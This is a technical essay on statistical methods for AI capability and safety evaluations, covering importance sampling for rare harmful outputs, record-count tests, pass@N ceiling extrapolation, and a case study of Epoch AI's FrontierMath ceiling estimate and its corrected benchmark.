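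Measuring elicitation probabilities can take many samples. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers will probably not appear in 500 samples, and an evaluator would have to repeat the sampling for every query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, uses importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. The researchers draw answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model, then correct the estimate for the difference between the two versions.

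The unsafe version is made by altering the original model's internal activity in a direction associated with refusing or misbehaving. Each answer sampled from it is given a weight, which is the probability that the original model would give that answer divided by the probability that the unsafe version would. The estimate is the sum of the weights for the harmful answers divided by the total number of samples. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version does so 20% of the time. In 500 samples, the unsafe version produces about 100 harmful answers with an average weight of 1/2,000. The estimate is then (100 × 1/2,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

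The correction works only if the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can. It becomes noisy if the two models differ too much, because a few answers then receive most of the total weight. Angell and colleagues keep the models close by mixing the original's predictions into the altered model's, or by switching back to the original partway through an answer. They choose the settings that should give the least variable estimates.

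Researchers tested importance sampling on five models with 313 harmful requests and compared its estimates with those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request. The estimates were similar, but importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Testing only one answer per request can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of them produced a harmful answer at least once in 10,000 ordinary samples.

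The worst-case forecast described earlier used 7,725 queries, made up of 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests. Rewording a request could change its probability by several orders of magnitude. The researchers randomly assigned 30% of the queries to evaluation and used the other 70% to stand in for deployment. They estimated the chance that at least one of n new queries has a probability above τ as 1 − F(τ)ⁿ, where F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with a probability of τ or less.

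The accuracy of that forecast is weaker evidence than it seems. Nearly every original request had rewordings in both the evaluation and deployment sets, so the "unseen" queries were new wordings of requests already evaluated. The deployment set was also only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set. Because F comes directly from the observed queries, without a fitted tail, the formula gives a zero chance of exceeding the highest probability already seen. The formula therefore can't replace Jones and colleagues' extrapolation, but importance sampling could supply more realistic probabilities for it.

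Importance sampling needs access to the model's weights, but Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use only its answers in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They break a rare event into stages. For example, an event with a probability of one in 1,000 might consist of three stages, each with a probability of one in ten given the one before. At each stage they keep the prompts that produced the most severe behaviour, generate variations on them and estimate the chance of reaching the next stage. Multiplying these chances gives the overall probability, in some cases after as few as 200 evaluations.

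Eshra and colleagues used this method to study excessively long or repetitive answers. Their prompts came from an artificial distribution over strings of tokens, and changing that distribution changed the estimates substantially. They therefore present the results as controlled comparisons between models rather than estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

### When future attempts differ from past ones

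The forecasts of Jones, Angell and their colleagues assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. A return level likewise assumes that further attempts come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. In the running example, the further attempts would have to use the same model, graders, token limits and mix of eight scaffolds.

The mix of attempts affects a return level more than it affects the endpoint. Suppose all hundred scores above 0.60 came from one scaffold. Someone who noticed this would use only that scaffold, and 40% of their attempts would score above 0.60 instead of 5%. The one-in-20,000 level would rise from 0.76 to 0.78, while the endpoint would stay at 0.80.

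In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well past conversations substitute for future ones. They had a new model answer messages from conversations with its predecessor, counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the rates with those after release. For GPT-5.4, the difference between old and new conversations alone changed the rates by a factor of at most about 2.5. Differences between the simulated and real software environments caused most of the larger errors. The worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for a behaviour whose true rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. This suggests that capability tests should reproduce later users' tools and software as well as their tasks.

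Williams and colleagues forecast how often misbehaviour occurs rather than its most extreme case, which can be much more sensitive to small changes in the distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard overall measures and still differ by any amount at the extreme. For example, adding two unusually dangerous queries per million barely changes the average but can determine the worst result in a deployment of a million queries.

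Evaluators would have some protection if they could bound how much more common high scores might become. If every high score is at most ρ times as likely among future attempts as among past ones, the return level for ρm past attempts is at least as high as the return level for m future ones. In the scaffold example, ρ is 8, so the evaluators could allow for the change by reporting the one-in-160,000 level, which is 0.78. But no value of ρ is large enough if a new scaffold can reach scores that none of the old ones could.

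## What the count of records shows

Evaluators can check whether later attempts came from the same distribution as earlier ones by counting the records in their log. A record is an attempt that scores higher than all earlier attempts, and the first attempt always counts as one. If conditions stay the same, the number of records follows a known probability distribution, and evaluators can use it without fitting a tail, choosing a threshold or knowing the score distribution.

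### The law under constant conditions

Suppose the scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, so that no two are equal. Each of the first n attempts is then equally likely to be the best of the n, so attempt n is a record with probability 1/n. Adding up these probabilities gives

expected records in n attempts = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.577

Whether attempt n is a record does not depend on which earlier attempts were records, because reordering the earlier attempts leaves their maximum unchanged. The variances therefore also add up, to about ln n − 1.07.

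| Attempts | Expected records | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| 2,000 | 8.2 | 2.6 |
| 20,000 | 10.5 | 3.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | 3.6 |

In *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards*, an introduction to record theory, Glick says that most people expect far more records than this. Glick checked the law against 65 years of monthly rainfall in Vancouver, counting record highs and lows for each calendar month, both forwards and backwards in time. The 48 counts averaged 4.77, compared with the 4.76 predicted by the law.

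The law holds if every order of the same scores is equally likely, which evaluators can guarantee by shuffling. The scores do not have to be independent. If evaluators ran the eight scaffolds of the running example in shuffled order, the law holds even if some scaffolds are much better than others.

### Long waits are normal

The best of n + m attempts is equally likely to be any of them, so the record after n attempts has probability n/(n + m) of remaining unbroken after m more. In the running example, the record has a 50% chance of remaining unbroken after another 2,000 attempts and a 10% chance after another 18,000.

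The expected wait for the next record is infinite. To see this, add up the chances that the wait lasts longer than 0, 1, 2, … attempts, which gives

n/n + n/(n + 1) + n/(n + 2) + …

After a record at attempt n, the expected wait for the next record is n times the tail of the harmonic series, which is infinite. Glick credits the result to K. N. Chandler, who published it in 1952. The median wait is finite, at about n attempts, but it grows quickly from one record to the next. It is 26 attempts after the fourth record and 1,316 after the eighth.

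A long run without improvement is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling. Suppose the best score in the running example came at attempt 500, and the next 1,500 attempts did not beat it. A chart of the best score so far would be flat for three-quarters of its length, but a plateau this long or longer occurs at least 25% of the time under constant conditions, whether or not the scores have an endpoint. For a plateau to be surprising at the 5% level, the last record would have to come within the first 100 attempts. Even then, the most likely explanation would be that later attempts were worse, perhaps because the evaluators had tried their best ideas first.

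The same formula applies when evaluators try something new. If they run a ninth scaffold 250 times and it is exactly as good as the existing mix, it has only a 250/2,250 (11%) chance of setting a record. Failing to set one is therefore weak evidence about whether the new scaffold is better.

### Why the count reveals nothing about headroom

Records depend only on the order of the scores, so replacing every score with its logit, or with any other strictly increasing function of it, leaves the same attempts as records. The logit moves an endpoint of 1 to infinity, so the same sequence of records is equally compatible with a finite endpoint and with none. For example, 2,000 attempts produce 8.2 records on average whether the scores are spread evenly up to a limit of 0.80 or follow a bell curve with no upper limit.

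The 90% chance of a new record within 18,000 attempts therefore does not indicate how large the improvement would be. The typical best score rises by less than 0.03 under the fitted tail, but would rise by about 0.09 under an exponential tail with the same average exceedance.

The sizes of the gains do contain information about the tail. After a record at x, the next record is a fresh draw from the part of the distribution above x. Under the generalized Pareto fit, its average excess over x is the scale at x, σ + ξ(x − u), divided by 1 − ξ. For a shape of −0.25, this is one-fifth of the distance from x to the endpoint, so the average gain shrinks as records approach the endpoint. With an exponential tail, the average gain stays constant.

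| Record above 0.60 | Average score, endpoint at 0.80 | Average score, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Second | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Third | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Fourth | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Fifth | 0.73 | 0.80 |

The averages separate slowly, and individual sequences vary a lot. The standard deviation of the fifth record is 0.03 in the middle column and 0.09 in the right-hand column, so a fifth record of 0.74 would not be unusual in either.

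The hundred scores above 0.60 also contain only about five records on average, and hence four gains. Even if the evaluators already knew the endpoint, estimating the shape from four gains would give a standard error of about 0.125, compared with 0.025 from all hundred exceedances. An evaluator who has the full log should fit the tail to every high score and ignore which ones were records.

In sport, people often have only the records. *Evolution of athletic records* (2007) points out that records keep improving even if athletes do not, so a new record is noteworthy only if the gain is larger than chance would produce. By that standard, the paper found real improvement in 20% to 50% of the world-record disciplines it examined.

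### Testing whether conditions changed

More records than expected suggest that later attempts had an advantage. In 2,000 attempts under constant conditions, 13 or more records occur about 5% of the time, and 15 or more about 1% of the time. Fifteen records would suggest that the elicitation methods were improving, but a model update, a larger token budget or a more lenient grader could also produce that many. If attempts built on earlier solutions, a high count is expected. If the 2,000 attempts form 200 chains of ten, counting each chain as one attempt lowers the expected number of records to 5.9.

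Counting records within each scaffold helps locate the change. A single scaffold's 250 attempts should contain about 6.1 records, so the eight together should contain about 49, with a standard deviation of 6. If the evaluators ran the scaffolds one after another and found 15 records overall but close to 49 within scaffolds, the later scaffolds were probably better, while conditions within each scaffold stayed roughly constant. If the within-scaffold total is also higher than expected, conditions changed between attempts with the same scaffold.

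In the 1950s, F. G. Foster and Alan Stuart proposed formal tests based on record highs and lows. Glick recounts their comparison of annual rainfall at Oxford with results from British athletics championships, where records were much more common. One of their tests uses the number of record highs minus the number of record lows, which averages zero under constant conditions and rises when scores drift upwards.

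Record lows are of little use when many attempts score exactly 0, as on a hard task. Evaluators can instead count record highs backwards from the last attempt, because forward and backward highs have the same joint distribution as highs and lows, as Glick notes. For 2,000 attempts, the forward count minus the backward count has a standard deviation of 3.8. If the evaluators count 15 records forwards and 5 backwards, the difference of 10 is 2.6 standard deviations above zero.

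All these tests can miss a large improvement. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, studied scores that rise by a small amount c per attempt. The chance of a record at attempt n is then approximately

1/n + cIₙ

where Iₙ depends on the distribution. For bounded scores Iₙ grows with n, because old scores crowd just below the endpoint and even a small rise can lift a new attempt over them. For scores with heavy, unbounded tails it shrinks.

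In the running example, the count of records would usually miss a steady improvement in conditions that raises scores by 0.1 between the first and last attempts, even though the bounded tail should make drift relatively easy to detect. If the fitted tail keeps its shape and moves steadily upwards by that amount, the expected number of records rises from 8.2 to about 11. The evaluators would count 14 or more, enough to reject constant conditions at the 5% level, only about one time in five. A rise of 0.2, as large as the distance from the threshold to the endpoint, would bring the expected count to about 14.

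Comparing averages would easily detect the same drift. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, a total rise of 0.1 makes the second thousand attempts score 0.05 higher on average than the first thousand, which is about 11 standard errors. The record count is more useful when a change affects only the top scores, such as when a new tool occasionally lets the system solve a puzzle it couldn't solve before, or when nobody kept the scores that weren't records.

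### More attempts or better attempts

Effort and methods both tend to grow during an elicitation campaign. Statisticians developed models of each to explain why athletes break records so often.

In 1975 Mark Yang modelled a growing population of athletes whose ability stays the same. In round n, Nₙ new competitors take part, and one of them sets a record with probability

Nₙ/(N₁ + N₂ + … + Nₙ)

by the same symmetry argument as before. If each round has a times as many competitors as the last, the chance of a record in a round settles at (a − 1)/a instead of falling towards zero. As Krug, in *Records in a changing world*, recounts, Yang estimated that a was about 1.08 from one Olympic Games to the next. That gives a record in an event about once in 13 or 14 Games, so population growth could not explain how often records fell.

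If evaluators double the number of attempts every week, about half of all weeks will bring a new best score even if no method ever improves. A chart of the best score by date would then look like steady progress in elicitation. Counting records by attempt number instead of by date removes this effect.

In 1985, Rocco Ballerini and Sidney Resnick responded to Yang's result with a model of improving athletes. The score on attempt n is Yₙ + cn, where the Yₙ are independent draws from one distribution and c is the gain per attempt. If that distribution has a finite mean, the chance that attempt n sets a record approaches a positive constant as n grows, however small the gain. For a Gumbel distribution with scale b, the constant is 1 − e^(−c/b).

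| What changes | Chance of a record late in the series |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/n per attempt |
| Attempts per round grow by a factor a | (a − 1)/a per round |
| Scores rise by c per attempt | A positive constant, 1 − e^(−c/b) for Gumbel scores |
| Scores spread out as a power of n | Above 1/n, for example proportional to (ln n)/n for an exponential tail |
| Scores fall by c per attempt | For Gumbel scores, so low that records eventually stop |

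The fourth row comes from Krug, who studied distributions that widen over time. It would apply if the evaluators turned to riskier methods that failed more often but sometimes did much better. Under Krug's model, a bounded distribution with a shape of −0.25 would have a record rate proportional to n^(−0.8), because its upper endpoint rises as the distribution widens. Records would then be more frequent than under constant conditions, even if the average score did not rise.

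The count of records is not always enough to distinguish these explanations. The best of *a* independent Gumbel scores with scale *b* has the same distribution as a single score raised by *b* ln *a*. Doubling the number of attempts from each round to the next therefore produces the same record rate as keeping the number fixed and raising all scores by a further 0.69*b* each round. Telling the two apart requires knowing how many attempts were made in each round.

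*On the records* (2017) suggests another clue, which is that one record makes another more likely when scores drift upwards but less likely when they spread out. Wergen (2012), in *Records in stochastic processes*, shows that upward drift has this effect when the score distribution has a heavy tail, but the opposite effect when scores are bounded. Capability scores are bounded, so both kinds of change would make one record reduce the chance of another, and a typical log has too few records to measure the effect anyway.

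None of these trends can continue forever on a scale that ends at 1. Elicitation also tends to improve in jumps, when somebody finds a better scaffold or fixes a broken tool, so a constant gain per attempt is at best a rough average. Extrapolating a record rate from last month's improvements means assuming that evaluators will keep finding new ones at the same pace, and the record count contains no evidence about whether they will.

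### Ties and coarse scores

With coarse scores, an attempt can tie the current best. Statisticians call an attempt a strong record if it beats the best score so far, and a weak record if it beats or ties that score. *Rounding Effects in Record Statistics* (2012) shows that rounding reduces the number of strong records by turning some true improvements into ties. The effect is greatest for bounded scores, which cluster in the top few levels.

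Suppose a grader in the running example rounds every score down to a multiple of 0.1. The highest possible score is then 0.70, which about one attempt in 320 reaches. Once an attempt scores 0.70, there can be no more strong records, and there can never be more than eight in total, one for each level from 0 to 0.70. The weak-record count, however, increases with every later 0.70. An evaluator who compared either count with the expected 8.2 could mistake the effect of rounding for a change in conditions.

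Rounding also creates ties in weather records. *Spatio-temporal modeling for record-breaking temperature events in Spain* (2024) uses daily temperatures rounded to a tenth of a degree, and on average 7.4% of the weak records (values that match or beat the current record) at a station after the first year were ties. The second value to reach the current record has a one-half chance of being a true record before rounding, the third has a one-third chance, and so on. Evaluators can count ties as these fractions, or break them at random many times and average the counts. Either method restores the expected count of 8.2 under constant conditions, but neither can recover improvements that the rounding hid.

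This correction assumes that the tied scores differed before rounding. But two correctly graded perfect solutions may be equally good, and no later attempt can beat a score of 1. Evaluators should therefore stop counting records once an attempt reaches that score.

### Logs that leave out failures

Some logs include only successful attempts. If success means a score above 0.60, the running example's log would have a hundred entries. The record law still applies to them because they are independent draws from the upper part of the same distribution. The expected number of records is about 5.2, with a standard deviation of 1.9, and the current record has a 10% chance of remaining the highest score after 900 more successes. To convert those 900 successes into a number of attempts, the evaluators need the success rate, which they can't calculate from this log because it omits the failures.

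A leaderboard that lists only new best scores is harder to interpret, because the number of records is uninformative without the total number of attempts. Fifteen records would be expected from about 1.8 million attempts under constant conditions, but they could also come from a few hundred attempts with rapidly improving methods.

The scores on the leaderboard are not conclusive either. Feuerverger and Hall (1996), in *On distribution-free inference for record-value data with trend*, examined maximum likelihood estimates of a linear trend from records alone. The estimates were very sensitive to the assumed distribution of the scores around the trend. With the wrong distribution, the estimated starting level could stay wrong however many records were available. Feuerverger and Hall proposed a method that does not require choosing a distribution but still assumes a linear trend.

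Evaluators can also lose information by stopping attempts early to save money. Glick became interested in records through laboratory tests to find the weakest board in a batch of timber. The laboratory can stop each test as soon as a board survives the lowest breaking load so far, so only about 7.5 boards break, on average, in a batch of 1,000. Similarly, evaluators could end any attempt that can no longer beat the best score. They would still know every record and when it occurred, so the record test would still work. But they would have only partial scores for most of the hundred best attempts, and the tail fit requires full scores.

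## Pass/fail tasks and the FrontierMath ceiling

A tail fit needs scores with many levels, but many capability tests record only whether each attempt passed. Evaluators can still estimate a ceiling if they have many pass/fail tasks, because the share solved grows with repeated attempts and may level off. The research group Epoch AI tried this in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025). It had OpenAI's GPT-5 attempt each of 290 very hard mathematics problems 32 times and concluded that further attempts would probably not raise the share solved above 50%. Eight months later it released a corrected version of the benchmark, on which GPT-5 appears to score 55%.

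### From success probabilities to a ceiling

Suppose an evaluator runs a fixed method on M tasks, and each attempt at task i succeeds with probability pᵢ, independently of the other attempts. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ. Averaging over the tasks gives pass@N, the expected share of tasks solved at least once:

pass@N = (1/M) Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ]

As N grows, (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ approaches zero for every task with pᵢ above zero and stays at 1 for the others. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that pass@N therefore approaches the share of tasks with pᵢ above zero. With scaffold A in the ten-puzzle test, six puzzles have p = 0.5 and four have p = 0, so pass@N is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5ᴺ) and the ceiling is 0.60. This kind of ceiling is an endpoint because it applies to only one method.

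The share of tasks a system solves over repeated attempts depends on how its successes are spread across tasks, as well as on its average success rate. If a system had a 29% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would solve more than 99.99% of them in 32 attempts. GPT-5 averaged 29% on FrontierMath but solved only 46% of the problems in 32 attempts, because its successes were concentrated on some of them.

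With n attempts at each task, evaluators can estimate pass@N directly for any N up to n. If c of the n attempts succeeded, a random subset of N attempts contains no success with probability

C(n − c, N) / C(n, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Subtracting this from 1 and averaging over the tasks gives an unbiased estimate. For N above n there are no such subsets, so evaluators have to extrapolate.

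### Zero or just very small

No number of failures can show that a task's success probability, p, is exactly zero. The chance that 132 attempts all fail is (1 − p)¹³², which stays above 5% as long as p is below about 2.2%. (The common shortcut, 3 divided by the number of attempts, gives 2.3%.) So after 132 failures, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that p is between zero and 2.2%. If p is at the top of that range, another hundred attempts would probably include at least one success. Even after 10,000 failures, p could still be as high as 0.03% at the same confidence level.

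Tasks with no successes so far also include some that the system can solve but has been unlucky on. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) gave the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 128 attempts at each problem in a mathematics collection and set aside 1,000 problems that it never solved. The model then made 1,280 fresh attempts at each of these. In an average batch of 128 fresh attempts, it solved 19.5% of the 1,000 problems. A language model graded the answers, so a few of those successes may be false, but counting all 1,000 problems as out of reach would still have been badly wrong.

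*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) likewise notes that the share of tasks still unsolved after a smaller budget of 32 attempts does not identify the share with p = 0.

### Three families of curves

To extrapolate, evaluators have to assume something about how success probabilities vary from task to task.

Under a **power law**, the unsolved share falls in proportion to N^(−α), so each doubling of N removes the same fraction of the tasks that remain. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows how this can arise. If the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with parameters α and β, the unsolved share for large N is approximately

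(Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)) N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function. A small α means that many tasks have probabilities close to zero, so the unsolved share falls slowly.

Researchers have often extrapolated pass@N by fitting a straight line to log pass@N against log N. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) lists several faults in this method. The points all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are noisier than others. The line can also rise past 100%. The most serious fault for estimating a ceiling is that the unsolved share may be a sum such as AN^(−a) + BN^(−b), in which a large, fast-shrinking term hides a small, slow-shrinking one until N is large. A fit to small N then mostly captures the fast-shrinking term, although the slow one determines the results at large N.

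Their alternative is the **beta-binomial** model, which fits the beta distribution directly to the number of successes on each task. The probability of s successes in n attempts is

C(n, s) B(s + α, n − s + β) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, and the evaluator chooses α and β to make the observed counts most likely. Kazdan and colleagues also direct each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, since easy tasks contribute little information about large N. They tested forecasts for up to 1,000 attempts on programming, mathematics and harmful-request benchmarks, using 10,000 recorded attempts per task as the truth. Their method came closest across models and data sets. But they assume that every p lies strictly between 0 and 1, which fixes the ceiling at 100% before anyone looks at the data.

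A **zero-inflated** model allows a lower ceiling. It assigns a share π₀ of the tasks a probability of exactly zero and lets the rest follow some other distribution. In the simplest version, all solvable tasks have the same failure probability ε, and the unsolved share is

π₀ + (1 − π₀)εᴺ

The ceiling is 1 − π₀. The model provides an estimate of it only because it assumes that the tasks with zero probability of success aren't mixed with a group whose probability is tiny but positive.

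### More tasks do not replace more attempts

Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that even a very large benchmark generally can't reveal which curve is right. With n attempts per task, the chance of any particular number of successes is a polynomial in p of degree at most n. The results therefore reveal only the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ over the tasks. For N above n, pass@N also depends on the averages of higher powers. Adding tasks makes the estimates of the first n averages more precise but doesn't reveal the higher ones.

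Two made-up benchmarks show the problem. In benchmark A, half the tasks have a success probability of 25% and half have 75%. In benchmark B, an eighth of the tasks are impossible, an eighth are always solved, and the rest have a success probability of 50%.

| | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass@4 | pass@10 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark A | 50% | 78% | 84% | 97% | 100% |
| Benchmark B | 50% | 78% | 83% | 87% | 87.5% |

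With three attempts per task, benchmarks A and B produce zero, one, two and three successes in exactly the same proportions, so an evaluator could not tell which benchmark had the impossible tasks, even with a million tasks from each.

Singh and Singh measured the ambiguity using a public release of 10,000 attempts per problem by Llama 3 models. The 70-billion-parameter model would leave 3.1% of problems in the mathematics benchmark MATH unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The success counts from 16 attempts per problem are compatible with any share from 0.003% to 7.6%. With 64 attempts, the range narrows to 3.1% to 3.2%. These ranges assume an unlimited number of problems, so the proportions of success counts are known exactly. With only 128 problems and 16 attempts at each, a conservative 95% interval typically runs from almost zero to 27.5%.

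They also checked the beta-binomial model using 64 attempts per problem. For MATH, it forecast that 4.3% of problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, compared with an estimate of 3.0% from the full data. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it forecast 0.001%, compared with about 0.2% from the full data. Nearly all of that 0.2% came from a single problem, which the AI system solved in 13 of 10,000 attempts. It solved every other problem in more than a fifth of attempts, and a smooth curve fitted to those easy problems did not account for the much harder one.

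On the programming benchmark CodeContests, even 10,000 attempts reveal little about the model's ceiling. The model never solved 87 of the 140 tasks. If those 87 have a success probability of zero, the ceiling is 38%. Singh and Singh also tried a standard statistical correction that gives each unsolved task a success probability of about one in 20,000. This raises pass@1,000 only from 28.7% to 32.2%, but it raises the ceiling to 100%.

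### Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5

FrontierMath suits this kind of analysis because its answers are usually large integers or complicated expressions, which a model is unlikely to guess. Epoch AI used the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, the main set, and also had 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can search the web. The table gives the share of problems solved at least once and the gain, in percentage points, from each doubling of the number of attempts.

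| Attempts | GPT-5 | Gain | ChatGPT Agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | | 27% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 | 34% | 6.9 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 | 40% | 5.9 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 | 45% | 4.8 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 | 49% | 4.0 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 | | |

With each doubling of attempts, GPT-5's gain shrank by about one percentage point. If that linear trend continued, going from 32 to 64 attempts would add 0.5 points and further attempts would add nothing, for a cap of about 47%. Epoch AI allowed for gains to continue somewhat longer and rounded the cap to "below 50%".

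The linear rule cannot be exactly right, though. As long as any task has a probability between 0 and 1, more attempts raise pass@N, so the gains can shrink but never reach zero. A constant ratio avoids this. From 5.4 to 1.5 points over four steps, the average ratio between successive gains is (1.5/5.4)^(1/4), or about 0.73. The remaining gains then add up to

1.5 × 0.73/(1 − 0.73) ≈ 4 points

which puts the cap at about 50%. The individual ratios run from 0.64 to 0.83, and using either extreme for all later doublings would give a cap of 49% or 54%.

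A constant ratio is the same as a zero-inflated power law, in which the unsolved share falls towards π₀ instead of zero. The next table compares it with the other curves. Each curve's parameters are chosen to match GPT-5's results at 1 and 32 attempts.

| Assumption | 8 attempts (actual: 43%) | 1,024 attempts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law for the unsolved share | 40% | 59% | 100% |
| Beta distribution | 40% | 58% | 100% |
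| Some tasks at zero, the rest equally hard | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| Some tasks at zero, power law for the rest | 42% | 50% | 50% |

The last curve fits best, but it also has an extra parameter. The beta distribution implies that about 17 problems would have been first solved between the eighth and the thirty-second attempt, but only 11 were. With numbers this small, the shortfall is only suggestive evidence of levelling off.

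The good fit also doesn't show that half the problems were impossible. If every problem in the π₀ group had a success probability of one in 10,000 instead of zero, the predicted score at 32 attempts would rise by less than 0.2 points, too little to detect, but the ceiling would be 100%.

### The ten-problem check and the pooled cap

As a check, Epoch AI drew ten unsolved problems at random and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but it solved none of them. Because the problems were chosen for having gone unsolved, the new attempts are better evidence than the earlier ones. They put GPT-5's average chance of success per attempt on these ten problems at no more than about 0.3%.

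However, ten problems are a small sample of the 125 that no model in Epoch's records had solved. Even though GPT-5 solved none of the ten, up to about 31 of the 125 could have been solvable in another 100 attempts. The sample also excluded 31 problems that GPT-5 had failed but another model had solved, and these were the most likely to be solved with more attempts. Counting both groups, the check rules out a GPT-5 score above roughly 68% after 132 attempts. It cannot distinguish a cap of 47% from one of 50%, or even 60%.

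The wider estimate pooled 127 runs of various models, which together solved 165 problems, or 57%. Epoch sorted the runs into six groups, and at least two groups solved 140 of these problems. Capture-recapture methods use this kind of overlap. GPT-5 solved one problem that no other group solved, and ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems, probably because of its web search.

Epoch AI estimated a cap of 70% by adding 7 percentage points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and another 6 for all the other models combined. It assumed that the other models would together add as much as ChatGPT Agent alone and, to be cautious, that the gains came from entirely different problems.

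That estimate for all models depends heavily on the linear rule. ChatGPT Agent's gains were still large when its runs stopped, and their average ratio was 0.83. A constant ratio would add another 20 points for this system and raise its cap from 55% to 69%. The ratio rule gives a total above 100% under the same pooling arithmetic, which means no cap at all. The estimate for GPT-5 was fairly robust to the choice of rule because its curve had nearly flattened.

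Epoch AI called the pooled figure guesswork and stated several limits on the GPT-5 result:

- A software bug meant that GPT-5 ran at medium reasoning effort instead of high. On the usual scaffold, the scores were 25% and 27%, so the cap might be a few points higher at high effort.
- The curve could be growing without levelling off, only very slowly, for instance in proportion to log(log N).
- The runs could not separate a zero probability from a small one. A problem that takes ten steps, each with a 50% chance of success, would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of a solution, and Epoch would still count it as within reach.

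GPT-5 would fail such a ten-step problem 132 times in a row about 88% of the time.

### The corrected benchmark

Epoch also allowed for faulty problems. It knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and had originally estimated 7%, but it assumed 10% to be safe. The pooled cap left 30% of the problems unsolved, so Epoch attributed 10% to errors and described the other 20% as probably out of reach for current models.

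The true error rate was about four times the allowance. On May 11, 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released the corrected version on June 12. Its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes "small but critical errors in 42% of problems" and says that scores rose across the board, with the models in a similar order. According to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, staff corrected 123 problems in the main set and removed 5, out of 300 including the public ones.

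If the answer key is wrong, correct solutions are marked wrong every time. The results then look the same as for a problem with p = 0, and more attempts only strengthen the false impression that the system can't solve it. Reading the failed answers can reveal the fault. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that while evaluating GPT-5.2 Pro on Tier 4, a separate set of harder problems, Epoch found faults in two problems that had caused correct solutions from several models to be marked wrong.

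Epoch AI's *GPT-5* page now lists a score of 55% directly above the model's result on corrected Tier 4. This appears to be its score on corrected Tiers 1–3. The page doesn't give the reasoning effort or the number of runs, but the score is probably from a single run, as the one on Epoch's site was in 2025. The token limit doesn't obviously explain the rise, because the corrected benchmark allows a million tokens per problem, the same as the 32 runs in 2025.

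The corrections alone could account for most of the change. About 57% of the original main set was sound. If GPT-5 could never pass a faulty problem, and the faults were unrelated to difficulty, its original 29% would correspond to 51% of the sound problems, and the caps of 47% and 50% would correspond to 82% and 87%. These conversions are rough, because models probably passed some faulty problems. If they hadn't, the pooled runs, which had solved 57% of the original set by October 2025, would have solved practically every sound problem by then.

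With one attempt per problem, GPT-5 now scores higher than Epoch expected it to with any number of attempts, so the 50% cap was not a limit on the model's mathematical ability. The claim that 20% of FrontierMath was out of reach is also in doubt, because errors affected more problems than Epoch expected to remain unsolved for any reason.

The extrapolation may still have been accurate. Epoch predicted how GPT-5 would score in further attempts at the original problems, marked with the original answer key, so a score on different problems does not test the prediction. Running GPT-5 at medium effort several hundred more times on the original set would test it directly. Finding the model's ceiling on the corrected set would require a new pass@N curve, because the corrections may have changed the curve's shape as well as its height.

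### New models and better elicitation

Later models have scored far above these figures. The table lists the two versions of the benchmark separately. Except for GPT-5's average of 29%, the scores are headline results, not the share of problems solved over many attempts.

| Model | Original Tiers 1–3 | Corrected Tiers 1–3 | Original Tier 4 | Corrected Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29% | 55% | – | 22% |
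| GPT-5.2 Pro | – | – | 31% | – |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | – | 38% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 87% | – | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | 98% |

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports the result most comparable with the 2025 estimate, because it used the original problems. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% in one run, which matches the ceiling Epoch had estimated for GPT-5. That estimate applied only to GPT-5, so the new result does not contradict it, and 50% is still below the pooled cap of 70%. Claude Fable 5 scored 87%, which is above that cap, but both the model and the problems had changed.

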